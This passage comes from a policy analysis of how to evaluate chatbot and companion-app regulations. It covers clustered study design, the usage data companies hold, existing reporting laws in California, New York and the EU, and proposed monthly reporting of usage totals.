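The formula assumes that researchers randomize people individually. In a comparison between states, everyone in a state shares news, school holidays and local politics, so a million users in Washington aren't a million independent observations. Adding states would usually help more than adding users in the same state.

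A small study that finds no clear change in wellbeing is weak evidence that a rule failed. Changes in the product are much easier to detect, since testers can run thousands of conversations. If the product hasn't changed, there is little point in surveying users. If it has, the regulator can concentrate the expensive surveys on heavy users, who are most likely to notice the change.

### The data companies hold

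Chatbot companies can record when each user starts and stops talking, which model replies, what notifications the user gets and how the user rates the answers. They routinely run randomized tests of new versions, so they may already have experiments that would answer a regulator's questions. They don't know whether a user slept well or saw a friend, so someone would have to survey users and, with their consent, combine the answers with the companies' records.

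Existing laws require companies to report little of this. From July 2027, California's 2025 companion law, as passed, requires them to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret because it could rise if more users were in distress, the company detected distress better, or the app became more popular. Under Adam's Law, the public will get only a high-level summary of each audit. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but a small companion app would fall below its threshold of 45 million monthly users.

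JCOTS describes a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots, and recommends that legislators make companies more transparent. The most useful requirement for evaluating a rule would be for companies to report monthly totals of use, late-night use and unprompted messages, starting a year before the rule takes effect. The totals would be broken down by state, age group and model version, and companies would not have to hand over any conversations. An independent auditor should be able to recalculate the totals from the original records, because the levy researchers' error arose when they turned raw data into results.

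In August 2026, JCOTS still referred to "untested policy solutions" for chatbots. New York's first companion law had applied only since November 2025 and California's since January 2026, so even a prompt evaluation of either would cover little more than a year. JCOTS advises legislators to review a chatbot law's results once it is in force. That review would be more useful if they wrote into the law who must collect the data, from what date, and what result would lead them to change the rule.
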